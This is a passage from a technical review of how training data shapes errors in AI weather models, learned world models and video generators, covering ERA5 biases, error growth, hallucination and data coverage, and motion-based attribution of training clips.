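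Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that training on ERA5 still influences the models, but they caution that a resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove that it is the cause. Their comparison also can't repeat the hurricane removal test, because it used finished models that had all trained on strong storms. To test ERA5's suspected influence, researchers could train one copy of FGN on ERA5 and another on a version with corrected cyclone winds, then fine-tune both in the same way. If the second copy predicted stronger winds, the difference would measure how much of the weakness in the predicted winds came from ERA5.

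## Temperature and error growth in weather models: faults that run through a whole archive

Sun and colleagues could attribute FourCastNet's weak hurricane forecasts to missing storms because they could identify the storms, remove them from the training data and retrain the model. Some faults run through the whole archive, so there is no such group to remove. Most of ERA5 describes a climate cooler than today's, and none of its maps includes the smallest and fastest motions of the air. Researchers have linked each of these properties to an error that several AI weather models share, but the evidence is much stronger for the missing motions than for the cooler climate.

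### Winters that are too cold

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared the predictions of three models with ERA5. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet (a later version than the one in the hurricane experiment) forecast the weather some days ahead. ACE2 is a climate model that runs for decades and takes carbon dioxide levels as an input. The comparison covered land temperatures from December to February, without Greenland and Antarctica, in years that the models had not trained on. Every average was too cold. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

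| Model | Training years | Winters tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, 2 days ahead | 1979–2015 | 2020–2025 | −0.35 K |
| FourCastNet, 9 days ahead | 1979–2015 | 2020–2025 | −0.45 K |
| Pangu-Weather, 2 days ahead | 1979–2017 | 2020–2025 | −0.26 K |
| Pangu-Weather, 9 days ahead | 1979–2017 | 2020–2025 | −0.07 K |
| ACE2, continuous run | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1996–2010 | −0.35 K |

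Landsberg and Barnes then searched ERA5 for the period whose winters best matched the predictions. That period was typically 15 to 20 years too early. In the eastern United States, it was 20 to 25 years too early for the weather models and about 30 years for ACE2. The middle of each training period is about 25 years or more before the test winters, so the predictions fall between the training climate and the real one.

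The weather models' cold error was largest in their hottest forecasts. At nine days, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.91 K too cold and Pangu-Weather's were 0.34 K too cold. In the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no error and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models had too few examples of modern heat. In the training data, temperatures at least as cold as today's coldest tenth are two to three times as common as temperatures at least as hot as today's hottest tenth.

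ACE2 had the opposite pattern, with a larger error in the cold tail. Landsberg and Barnes attribute this to uneven warming since 1940, which raised the coldest winter temperatures faster than the warmest over much of the Northern Hemisphere. ACE2's error was also largest in the regions that had warmed most, and smaller in summer, which has warmed less than winter.

These explanations are plausible, but they are based on matching patterns. Landsberg and Barnes didn't retrain any of the models on different years, and other causes could produce some of the same errors.

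The weather forecasts started from US Global Forecast System maps but were compared with ERA5. If the American maps are slightly colder over land, the forecasts would be cold from the start, whatever the models had learned. Pangu-Weather's error shrank between day two and day nine, which fits this explanation better than a pull towards the old climate at every step of the rollout. However, a warm patch over Asia also reduced its nine-day average. FourCastNet's error grew, as it would with such a pull. ACE2 started from ERA5, so a difference in starting maps can't explain its error.

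Smoothing could have made FourCastNet's hottest forecasts too cool even if the training data had plenty of recent heat. The model's nine-day error was −0.45 K on average, about zero in the coldest tenth and −0.91 K in the hottest tenth. A uniform cold error of 0.45 K, plus a temperature range too narrow by about the same amount at each end, would give these figures. The blurring that probably weakened GraphCast's forecasts of heavy rain could narrow the range in this way.

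*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that a model trained on the historical record can use carbon dioxide, which rises every year, to infer the date instead of learning its effect on temperature. ACE2 may have done this. With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, a version of ACE2 failed to warm at the expected rate, whereas a physical model warms along with the ocean beneath it even when carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level. As a remedy, the paper proposes hiding some variables and removing the global average during training, which improved results for climates outside the training data.

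The best evidence that forecasts are biased towards the training climate comes from a 2024 study by Rackow and colleagues, which Landsberg and Barnes summarise. It tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a warmer 2049. The forecasts were generally too warm in 1955, slightly too cold in 2023 and much too cold in 2049. A constant offset in the starting maps would not explain this change from too warm to too cold. But the study varied the inputs rather than the training data, so it can't show which training years are responsible.

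### Old data and less accurate data

Retraining on different years would test the explanation directly. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares a model first trained on 1979–2022 with one first trained on 1993–2022. Dropping the 14 oldest years made no difference to forecast skill in the northern hemisphere and only a small difference in the southern hemisphere.

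That result doesn't settle the question of cold winters. The developers fine-tuned both models on data from 2016–2022. Fine-tuning strongly influences the finished model, so it may have hidden the effect of the older years. They also measured skill by large-scale pressure patterns from June to December 2023, and an error of a few tenths of a kelvin in winter temperatures might not affect that score.

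Older years differ in data quality as well as climate. ERA5 goes back to 1940, but *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) explains that early AI models trained only on data from 1979 onwards because scarce satellite observations make the earlier reanalysis less accurate. ACE2 trained on 67 years of data, 39 of them before 1979. Its cold error could therefore reflect an older climate, a less accurate archive or both.

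GenFocal, the model in *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues, 2024), corrects the biases of a coarse climate simulation and then adds local detail. It learns both steps from ERA5 and doesn't make forecasts. The paper retrains the first step on different decades and compares the model's output for US summers in 2010–2019 with ERA5. The table shows the average bias for temperature and pressure, and the error at the 99th percentile for temperature and wind.

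| Training years | Temperature bias (K) | Extreme heat error (K) | Extreme wind error (m/s) | Pressure bias (Pa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 30 |
| 1970s | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 57 |
| 1980s | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 51 |
| 1990s | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 28 |
| 1960s–1990s | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 44 |
| 1980s–1990s | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 40 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that training only on data from before 1979 makes the model substantially worse. The results for extreme winds support this most clearly. For average temperature, however, training on the 1960s worked about as well as training on the 1980s, and for pressure it worked better. The largest improvement in predicting average temperature came between the 1980s and the 1990s, when satellites were already in use. The 1990s were also closer to the climate of the test years, so some of that improvement may be unrelated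 to the quality of the archive.

Adding the 1960s and 1970s to the two later decades raised the temperature bias from 0.41 to 0.53 K but reduced the extreme wind error from 0.48 to 0.39 m/s, probably because the older records, though less accurate, add examples of rare winds. To separate the effect of data quality from that of age, researchers could rebuild the reanalysis of the 1990s without satellite observations and train one model on each version. Both versions would cover the same weather and differ only in accuracy.

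### Why small errors grow too slowly

Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting states to see how far the forecasts drift apart. In a physical model, a tiny difference grows first among small, fast motions and then spreads to larger ones. The smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Each halving of the initial error adds less useful forecast time than the one before, and the total gain is finite. If errors doubled every day regardless of their size, each halving would add a full day.

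In AI weather models, small initial differences grow slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. The models are still chaotic, but they lack rapid early growth. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to coarse-graining, which means leaving small scales, fast changes or some variables out of the training data. The physical model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and AI weather models usually train on maps 6 to 24 hours apart.

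To test the explanation, the researchers needed a system that they could record completely. They used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a toy atmosphere. Their version has eight slow variables, X, which represent large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, Y, which change about ten times as quickly, for a total of 256. In its usual form, the equation for a slow variable is

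dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + F − C(Yᵢ,₁ + … + Yᵢ,₃₂)

The first term passes disturbances between neighbouring variables, −Xᵢ damps them, and F is a constant push that keeps the system moving. The last term is the feedback from the fast variables, Y, and C sets its strength. Leaving Y out of the training data hides the source of this feedback, but its average effect still shows in how X changes.

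Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. In each set of six, three networks trained on the slow variables alone and three on both slow and fast variables. The training records were spaced 10, 5 or 1 numerical solver time steps apart.

Like an AI weather model, the forecasting network with the coarsest data made accurate forecasts and showed slow error growth. The network with the most complete data reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

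Predicting the past should be nearly impossible in such a system. Friction-like damping removes differences as time runs forward, so running the equations backwards amplifies small errors until the solution blows up. The network trained on the most complete data also blew up, but the one trained on the coarsest data predicted the past with some skill. A network trained on ERA5 could also predict the past, for up to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. This is further evidence that networks trained on coarse data learn a smoother, more reversible system than the real one.

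The clearest test compares networks trained on records one solver step apart. Errors still grew slowly in networks trained only on the slow variables, but grew rapidly in those also trained on the fast ones. Since the architecture, loss and time step were the same, the missing fast variables must be the cause. This makes blurring from the squared-error loss less likely as the main explanation. The fault also appeared even though Lorenz 96 involves no reanalysis, which is evidence against researchers' earlier suspicion that it came from something specific to reanalysis data.

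### A cause that improves the forecast

Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Pangu-Weather as a check on a real weather model because its developers had released four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network on its own, without further training. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, small differences grew faster, much as they do in a physical model. But forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remained skilful for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour step.

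This check is less conclusive than the Lorenz 96 experiment. The one-hour network has to run on its own output about 48 times to reach day two, while the 24-hour network reaches day nine in nine steps. Error that accumulates with each step could by itself shorten the useful forecast. The one-hour network also generated fine detail barely present in ERA5, and its errors didn't always grow fastest where it rained, as errors do in physical simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the network reproduces the real butterfly effect.

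They explain the loss of skill by the rapid error growth that comes from representing small motions. A model trained on coarse data avoids this growth because it learns only the average effect of those motions on large ones. In Lorenz 96, the network with the coarsest data had large-scale errors that grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

The effect of the missing detail therefore depends on the output. Its absence improves a forecast of next week's pressure pattern, but it may also make a set of forecasts agree too closely, which would give forecasters too much confidence. Every training record has the same gap, so deleting records can't repair this fault, and influence scores for single maps wouldn't help because no single map is at fault. Developers could add finer data, but these results suggest that doing so might reduce accuracy.

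### Judging a model against its own training archive

Models are often trained on ERA5 and then tested against it. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) recommends evaluating each model against the dataset it trained on. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, requires every model to train on ERA5 and tests them all against it. It acknowledges that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. Testing this way treats the models equally but can hide errors they all learned from the archive. If engineers tested the cart model with the same long tape measure used to produce its training data, they would find no error, and a model that predicted the true distance would appear to be wrong.

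Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in Ethiopia in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*. On about 7 per cent of mornings in 2014–2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 K colder than ERA5's 2m temperatures. The error appeared to be in ERA5, because short-range forecasts from ECMWF's physical model agreed with GraphCast and nothing else in ERA5 changed unusually on those days, including temperatures higher in the atmosphere.

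The error was in ERA5. Some Ethiopian weather stations often miss the report due at 9 a.m. local time and send one at noon instead. ERA5's procedure compares the noon reading with a forecast for 9 a.m. and usually rejects the reading because the difference is too large. When the difference falls just below the limit, the procedure accepts the reading, which raises ERA5's temperatures over a large area around the stations.

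GraphCast was trained on these faulty maps. On mornings without the fault, its forecasts for the region were still 0.14 K too warm, a larger warm error than in almost 99 per cent of land areas of the same size. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the model learned only a small part of the error.

A rough calculation suggests that GraphCast could have a bias this small without recognising the faulty days. In the sampled years, 0.5 to 8 per cent of mornings were faulty, with an average of about 4 per cent, and a typical error was about 3 K. A model that couldn't predict which mornings would be faulty would minimise its squared error by adding about 4 per cent of 3 K, or 0.12 K, to every forecast. The observed bias is close to that. Some other regions have errors just as large, so the fault may not have caused the bias at all. Retraining on corrected maps would show whether it did.

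For most forecast errors, it is harder to tell whether the fault lies in the model's weights or in an inaccurate starting state from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, kept GraphCast's weights fixed and used gradients to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched ERA5's record of the following two weeks as closely as possible. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent. The method requires data on the later weather, so it can't produce real forecasts.

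Some of the adjustments probably corrected errors in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Others seem to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Part of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted inputs.

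Vonich and Hakim also repeated the experiment for 12 dates with another reanalysis, MERRA-2, and got equal or slightly larger improvements, so the gains don't depend on testing GraphCast against ERA5, the archive it learned from. But this doesn't show how much of the original error came from GraphCast and how much from ERA5, and they write that the separation "remains ambiguous".

Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model as well as the starting state in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up on 36 dates in 2017. They added a correction with about 180,000 adjustable numbers to GraphCast's 36.7 million weights and fitted it separately for each date. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the ten-day error by 79 per cent, adjusting only the weights by 76 per cent, and adjusting both by 80 per cent. Errors in the starting state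 and errors in the weights explain the record about equally well, so a good fit can't identify the source of the error.

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. Their program kept a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the program adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the new starting states reduced each model's error in the large-scale pressure pattern.

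| Starting states | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

Adding the weight correction brought GraphCast's improvement back up to 75 per cent. But used without the new starting states, the correction made the forecast 9 per cent worse on day five, so it may reflect one particular weather situation or overfitting rather than GraphCast's own error.

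Pangu-Weather isn't a fully independent check either, because it also learned from ERA5, and its training data included 2017, the year of all the test dates. A fault that both models learned from ERA5 could pass the test and end up in the supposedly corrected starting state. Vonich and Hakim recommend further checks with additional models and independent observations.

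## A model of 210 simulated tasks: errors where data are missing

Hassanzadeh and colleagues knew which variables were missing from their toy atmosphere's training data because they had left them out. Developers of large world models rarely know what is missing from theirs. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) investigated whether a model's outputs can be used to find where its training data are sparse, and whether adding data there removes the resulting errors.

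Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks in ten domains, including walking, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Atari games. Each recording includes the actions taken. Each task also has a live simulator, so the researchers could collect new examples on demand. They trained a world model with 350 million weights on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

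The 200 training tasks contribute very different amounts of data. Each has 260 episodes, but an episode lasts 25 steps in some robot tasks and 1,000 in Atari games. The 20 largest tasks supply 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent.

### Three stages and three kinds of error

The model has an encoder, a dynamics component and a decoder. The encoder turns each frame into a code of 4,096 numbers, and the dynamics component generates the next code by refining random noise in a few steps. Hansen and Wang train the encoder and decoder first, then keep them fixed while training the dynamics component.

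They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match the environment, and distinguish three kinds: wrong perception, ignored actions and diverging scenes.

Wrong perception occurs before the model predicts anything. Hansen and Wang's example is a maze that was not in the training data. After encoding and decoding, the agent and the goal are in the right places, but the walls are those of a maze from the training data. The dynamics component then predicts movement through the wrong maze.

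Someone with the training data could find the maze with those walls and retrain the encoder and decoder without it. If the model then drew the walls of another maze, that would confirm where the original walls came from. The picture would still be wrong because the training data would still lack the new maze. The familiar maze only determines what the error looks like.

A model that ignores actions predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and measure how much the prediction error grows. If it grows by less than 10 per cent, they count the actions as ignored. The predicted future may look ordinary, so nothing in it points to a particular recording.

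An error where data are missing may still reflect a pattern in the rest of the data. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model of a small grid world on 150 trajectories from a near-expert agent. The model mostly predicted the result of the agent's usual action, whatever action they commanded. A model trained on 300,000 trajectories of the same kind responded to commands almost perfectly. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so the larger dataset probably contained enough unusual actions to learn from, whereas Kang and colleagues' extra clips of balls added no new speeds.

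In a diverging scene, something physically implausible happens during a rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. The real game doesn't produce that jump, so the training data contain no recording of it. Hansen and Wang report that such errors are most frequent in states with few training examples.

### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that can warn of an error without knowing the true future. For the round-trip residual, a program decodes the predicted code ẑ into a picture, encodes the picture again and measures how far the code has moved:

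residual = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A large residual suggests the predicted picture is unlike those the encoder learned from. Flow instability measures how much the estimate of the next frame shifts between refinement steps. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ when started from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of change between frames.

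They compared the signals with the actual errors in about 9,000 test sequences. They used PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely a picture matches the true one. Each rollout's score is its PSNR minus that of a baseline that repeats the last known frame. All three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so stronger warnings went with worse rollouts.

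Part of this correlation may come from how the measures are calculated. In an almost still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so the rollout score tends to be low. The signals are also high in such scenes because they are divided by the small amount of motion. Hansen and Wang's comparison across tasks somewhat supports this concern. The table shows how well different scores identify tasks where the model ignores actions or does no better than the repeated frame. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

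| Score | Actions ignored | Scene diverging |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames in the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Motion alone identifies diverging scenes almost as well as the signals do. The number of frames is a poor predictor, but this is only weak evidence against the coverage explanation, because an Atari game has many frames but also many different scenes to cover, whereas a pendulum looks much the same throughout. For four tasks, Hansen and Wang also mapped where the agent or object had been in the training data. The residual was highest near the edges of the visited area. This fits the coverage explanation, but edges may also be hard to predict for other reasons, such as contact with walls.

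RSI-Bench's *Label-Free Hallucination Prediction for a Pretrained World Model* reports a rank correlation of 0.57 for seed variance in a separate test of the released model on 300 sequences from 12 tasks. This isn't directly comparable with 0.80, because the test used only two random seeds and may have measured rollout error differently.

### Sampling the tasks evenly

To test whether coverage causes the errors, Hansen and Wang first changed only how often they sampled each task. They trained the encoder and decoder, and then the dynamics component, for 30,000 more steps each, giving each task, rather than each frame, an equal chance of selection. Across the 200 training tasks, the average rollout score rose by 0.88 dB, or about 18 per cent less squared pixel error. Even sampling raised the score by 0.42 dB when used only for the encoder and decoder, and by 0.68 dB when used only for the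 dynamics component. The model also became more sensitive to actions.

The gain is modest, and some of it may come from longer training. Hansen and Wang report the change from the base model but list no version that trained both parts for the extra steps with the old sampling. Anyone with enough computing power could run that control, because *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) includes the weights of both the base model and the evenly sampled one. Balancing the tasks is also a coarse way to improve coverage, because it gives more weight to tasks with short episodes but not to rare situations within a task.

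Sampling evenly made no useful difference on the ten unseen tasks, since reweighting existing examples can't add a maze that none of them contains. The rollout score was −12.44 dB before and −12.52 dB after, so the squared error was roughly 18 times that of repeating the last frame.

### Fifty new trajectories per task

Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories for each unseen task in several ways and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each collection. The training also included 50 new trajectories for each of ten familiar tasks. For the "curiosity" collection, a program used the world model to predict the results of possible action sequences, chose the sequence with the highest round-trip residual and carried it out in the simulator. The planning score measures how well a program performs the unseen tasks when it uses the model to choose actions. Random actions score 0.118.

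| New data | Encoder and decoder retrained | Rollout score (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | No | −11.66 | – |
| Agent does nothing | Yes | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | No | −11.29 | – |
| Random actions | Yes | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | Yes | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert agent | Yes | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Yes | +3.89 | 0.362 |
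| All combined | Yes | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in rollouts depended on retraining the encoder and decoder. Random-action data raised the score by only about 1 dB when those parts were frozen, but by 15 dB when they were retrained. Even recordings in which the agent did nothing raised it by 13 dB. Those recordings contain almost no information about the effects of actions, so the model had mainly lacked information about what the new tasks look like.

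The way the data were chosen mattered less for rollouts. The model trained on curiosity-driven data scored 0.34 dB higher than the one trained on random actions, and its lead over the model trained on expert data depended on the test. On recordings of human play, the model trained on human play scored 5.58 dB and the curiosity model 3.35 dB. On expert recordings, the curiosity model scored 2.66 dB and the human-play model 2.20 dB. Whether the training data cover enough therefore depends on the situations in which people will use the model.

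Models that predicted images better didn't always plan better. Those trained on new recordings of idle or random behaviour planned worse than the model given no new data. The planner starts its search from actions produced by a component trained to imitate recorded behaviour. If that component was also trained on the new recordings, the search may have started from idle or random actions. The planning scores are also noisy because they come from only three episodes per task.

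When the encoder and decoder were also retrained, every kind of new data raised the rollout score on the ten familiar tasks, from 4.24 dB to between 5.05 and 5.30 dB. The idle recordings gave the highest score. These gains may come from concentrating the training on 20 tasks instead of 200, since there is no sign that filling particular gaps mattered.

### Is coverage the cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". Elsewhere they write "primarily", which fits their results better. The new trajectories show that missing data contributed to the very large errors on unseen tasks, but not that it caused every such error, because all versions of the model shared one architecture.

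Replacing the base model's encoder and decoder might also fix these errors. Hansen and Wang tested four pretrained encoder and decoder pairs without fine-tuning them. These reconstructed the unseen tasks with a PSNR of 32 to 37 dB, compared with 17 dB for the base model's pair. One of the four had fewer weights than the base model's pair. All four had been trained on much larger collections of images or videos, which fits the coverage explanation, but their designs also differed from the base model's. Training one of those designs on only the 200 tasks would show how much the design contributes.

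Bateman and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the data limit how well a model can respond to actions. Their measure is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S. It expresses how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens next. They prove that

action effect explained by the model ≤ I(A; S′ | S)

If the recorded agent always takes the same action in a given state, the right-hand side is zero. But the proof compares both sides on the same mix of states and actions, so it doesn't rule out correct extrapolation to other actions. The cart model could learn only from pushes of 1 and still correctly predict the effect of a push of 4.

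Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models with billions of weights or to real robots with noisy sensors. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a real robot arm. They fine-tuned versions of a video model on six hours of human demonstrations, of a person playing freely with the objects, or of the robot playing by itself. They tested each version on clips of robots succeeding and failing, using a measure of visual difference in which lower is better. For successful attempts, the versions scored nearly the same, at 0.084, 0.086 and 0.082, in that order. For missed grasps, they scored 0.080, 0.071 and 0.066. Models trained on human-collected data often predicted that the robot would succeed when it had failed.

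Since the number of hours was the same, the difference must come from what the recordings contained. But more variety didn't always help. The version trained on human play gave the worst estimates of how often different robot controllers would succeed, and Yin and colleagues suspect that the variety in human play didn't match how the controllers behave. Some errors also remained with the robot's own play data, and the researchers list accumulated rollout error and differences in how the robot was controlled as possible causes.

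### Why an absent example has no score

The influence scores described earlier rank only examples in the training data, so they leave out missing ones. Suppose the cart model learned only from log A's three readings of 2.0, all taken on a dry floor. For a push of 4 on ice, it predicts 8, but the cart travels 12. Every reading equals the learned weight, so every influence score is zero, and removing one or two readings doesn't change the prediction. The scores therefore don't show that the error comes from the lack of readings on ice.

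In a large network, the scores would rarely all be zero, and nonzero scores could be more misleading. For the redrawn maze, recordings of the maze whose walls the model copied would probably score highest. Deleting those recordings would remove correct data without fixing the error.

The influence formula can estimate the effect of adding an example only if someone already knows the example's outcome. For a push of 1 on ice, the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, which correctly implies that adding the reading would raise the prediction. But the 3 comes from pushing the cart on ice, and anyone who has done that already has the missing record. Sun and colleagues likewise already had the storms they left out.

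Wrong perception is an exception because the encoder learns from pictures alone. A picture of the new maze is therefore one of the missing examples, and developers have it as soon as the error occurs.

### Looking for the gaps

In other cases, developers have to find where the data are sparse and collect more. Hansen and Wang could map coverage directly because their simulators provide the position of every object. With ordinary video, researchers have to estimate where a model is likely to fail.

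In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on real transitions to recognise predicted states that can't follow from the current one, such as an agent passing through a wall. In two navigation environments, the network detected errors with a score of up to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing, and marked the suspicious parts of the image. Developers could log these cases for retraining. But the network learns what is possible from recorded transitions, so it might also flag a real event that nobody had recorded.

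*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used maps of likely error to divide a training budget among 50 robot tasks. Its world model has 2.33 billion weights, well above the scale that Hansen and Wang tested. The program gave harder tasks a larger share of about 7,300 episodes, then drew the episodes at random within each task. Retraining on them improved the model, but they came from an existing pool of about 18,000, so the method can't find situations that the pool lacks.

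Trial collection goes further and gathers new data where the model seems weak. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes two ways to do this with real robots. In one, people explore the world model through a headset and look for places where it goes wrong. In the other, a program learns actions that earn high rewards in the model by exploiting its mistakes, and the robot then tries those actions in reality. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the results and repeated the process seven times for a humanoid robot.

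Any extra data might improve a model, so Bateman and colleagues compared 500 targeted episodes with 500 collected in other ways. All the episodes used a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. To collect the targeted episodes, their program favoured states that were rare in the existing data and actions whose effects were easy to tell apart. They trained one model on each dataset and measured the share of the arm's pixels that each model predicted correctly over 33 steps.

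| Training data | Arm pixels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 targeted episodes | 0.485 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery episodes | 0.272 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 episodes chosen by prediction error | 0.222 |

A hundred times more expert data made almost no difference, while 500 targeted episodes had a large effect. The same number of episodes chosen by prediction error made the model slightly worse. Bateman and colleagues suggest that broad exploration can create "islands" of data too far from the rest for the model to connect them. Their program stays close to the existing data and works outwards.

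The targeted episodes helped less with the block. When the arm pushed it away from its usual goal, the model with 300,000 expert episodes predicted 28.2% of the block's pixels correctly, compared with 20.1% for the model with targeted data.

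## Video generators: scoring clips by their effect on motion

Hansen and Wang, like Bateman and colleagues, improved their models by collecting new recordings, but developers of video generators often already have plenty of clips and need to choose which to train on. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) introduce Motive, which scores fine-tuning clips by their influence on the motion in a chosen video. They tested it mainly on two pretrained generators, Wan2.1 and Wan2.2. These models work from a written description rather than an action, but they make the same kinds of mistake as other video world models, such as making objects drift or change speed for no reason.

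The lay summary published with *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* raises the questions of which training videos taught a model "bad habits" of motion and which ones could fix them. The experiments show that Motive can find clips that improve motion, but they don't test whether it can find the clips that caused a bad habit.

### Backgrounds and long clips

An ordinary influence score compares gradients of a loss averaged over the whole frame, and most of a typical frame is background. Suppose a ball rolling across a table covers 5 per cent of the frame and the model's error is the same everywhere. Then 95 per cent of the loss comes from the table and the wall, so a clip of a motionless ball on a similar table may score higher than a clip of a wheel rolling down a road. *CAER* (2026), a paper on action-conditioned world models, reports that background also dominates the training gradient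 when every part of the video counts equally.

Clip length also distorts the scores. When Wu and colleagues scored clips at their original lengths, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with length. For a query video of a floating object, the highest-scoring clips had no motion in common. The researchers then converted every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second, which cut the correlation by 54 per cent. The highest-scoring clips for the same query then showed waves, floating objects and surfers.

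### From moving pixels to a score

Motive first runs a tracking program, AllTracker, which estimates how far each pixel moves between frames. If a pixel moves dw across and dh down, the size of its motion is

M = √(dw² + dh²)

Motive rescales these values over the whole clip to weights between 0 and 1:

W = (M − M_min) / (M_max − M_min + 0.000001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. The weights form a motion mask, with values near 1 where the clip moves most and near 0 where it moves least. Each clip is scaled separately, so the mask doesn't show how much motion a clip has compared with others. A leaf that barely stirs can get as high a weight as an explosion in another clip.

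Wan works on compressed video, so Motive shrinks the mask to one weight for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. It then adds noise to the compressed clip and measures the model's squared error at each location when the model tries to separate the noise from the video. The motion-weighted loss is

L_motion = (1/F) × mean of (W × squared error) over all frames and locations

where F is the number of frames. Motive computes the gradient g of this loss with respect to the model's weights. The mask affects only this calculation and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

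The full loss of a diffusion model is an average over many noise levels and many random draws of noise. Motive uses a single noise level, step 751 of 1,000, and a single draw of noise for every clip. Using the same draw for all clips removes one source of chance differences between their scores. A random projection, P, then compresses each gradient from about 1.4 billion numbers to 512. The score of a clip z for a query video q is the cosine of the angle between their compressed gradients:

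score(z, q) = (P g_z · P g_q) / (‖P g_z‖ ‖P g_q‖)

As with TracIn, a positive score marks a clip as helpful and a negative score marks it as harmful, but here the score applies to the moving parts of the query.

The general influence formula has an inverse Hessian between the two gradients. Motive leaves it out by replacing it with the identity matrix. In Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits, the same omission made harmful training images look helpful.

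The cosine also doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so a clip that would barely change the model can score as highly as one that would change it a lot. Dividing the loss by F has no effect on the score because it changes only the gradient's size. The conversion to 81 frames corrects for clip length instead.

To choose clips for several motions at once, Motive counts votes. A clip gets a vote from each query for which its score is above a cutoff τ, set as a percentile:

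votes(z) = number of queries q for which score(z, q) > τ

In an example on the project page for NVIDIA's *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), a clip that passes the cutoff for rolling, spinning and sliding ranks above a clip that passes it for only two of them. Voting avoids comparing raw scores between queries, but it favours clips that are useful for many motions. With five queries per motion, a clip that helps only with free fall can get at most five votes out of 50.

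Scoring 10,000 clips with Wan2.1 took about 150 hours on one graphics processor, or 54 seconds per clip. Developers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them, so each new query takes about 54 seconds.

### What the shortcuts cost

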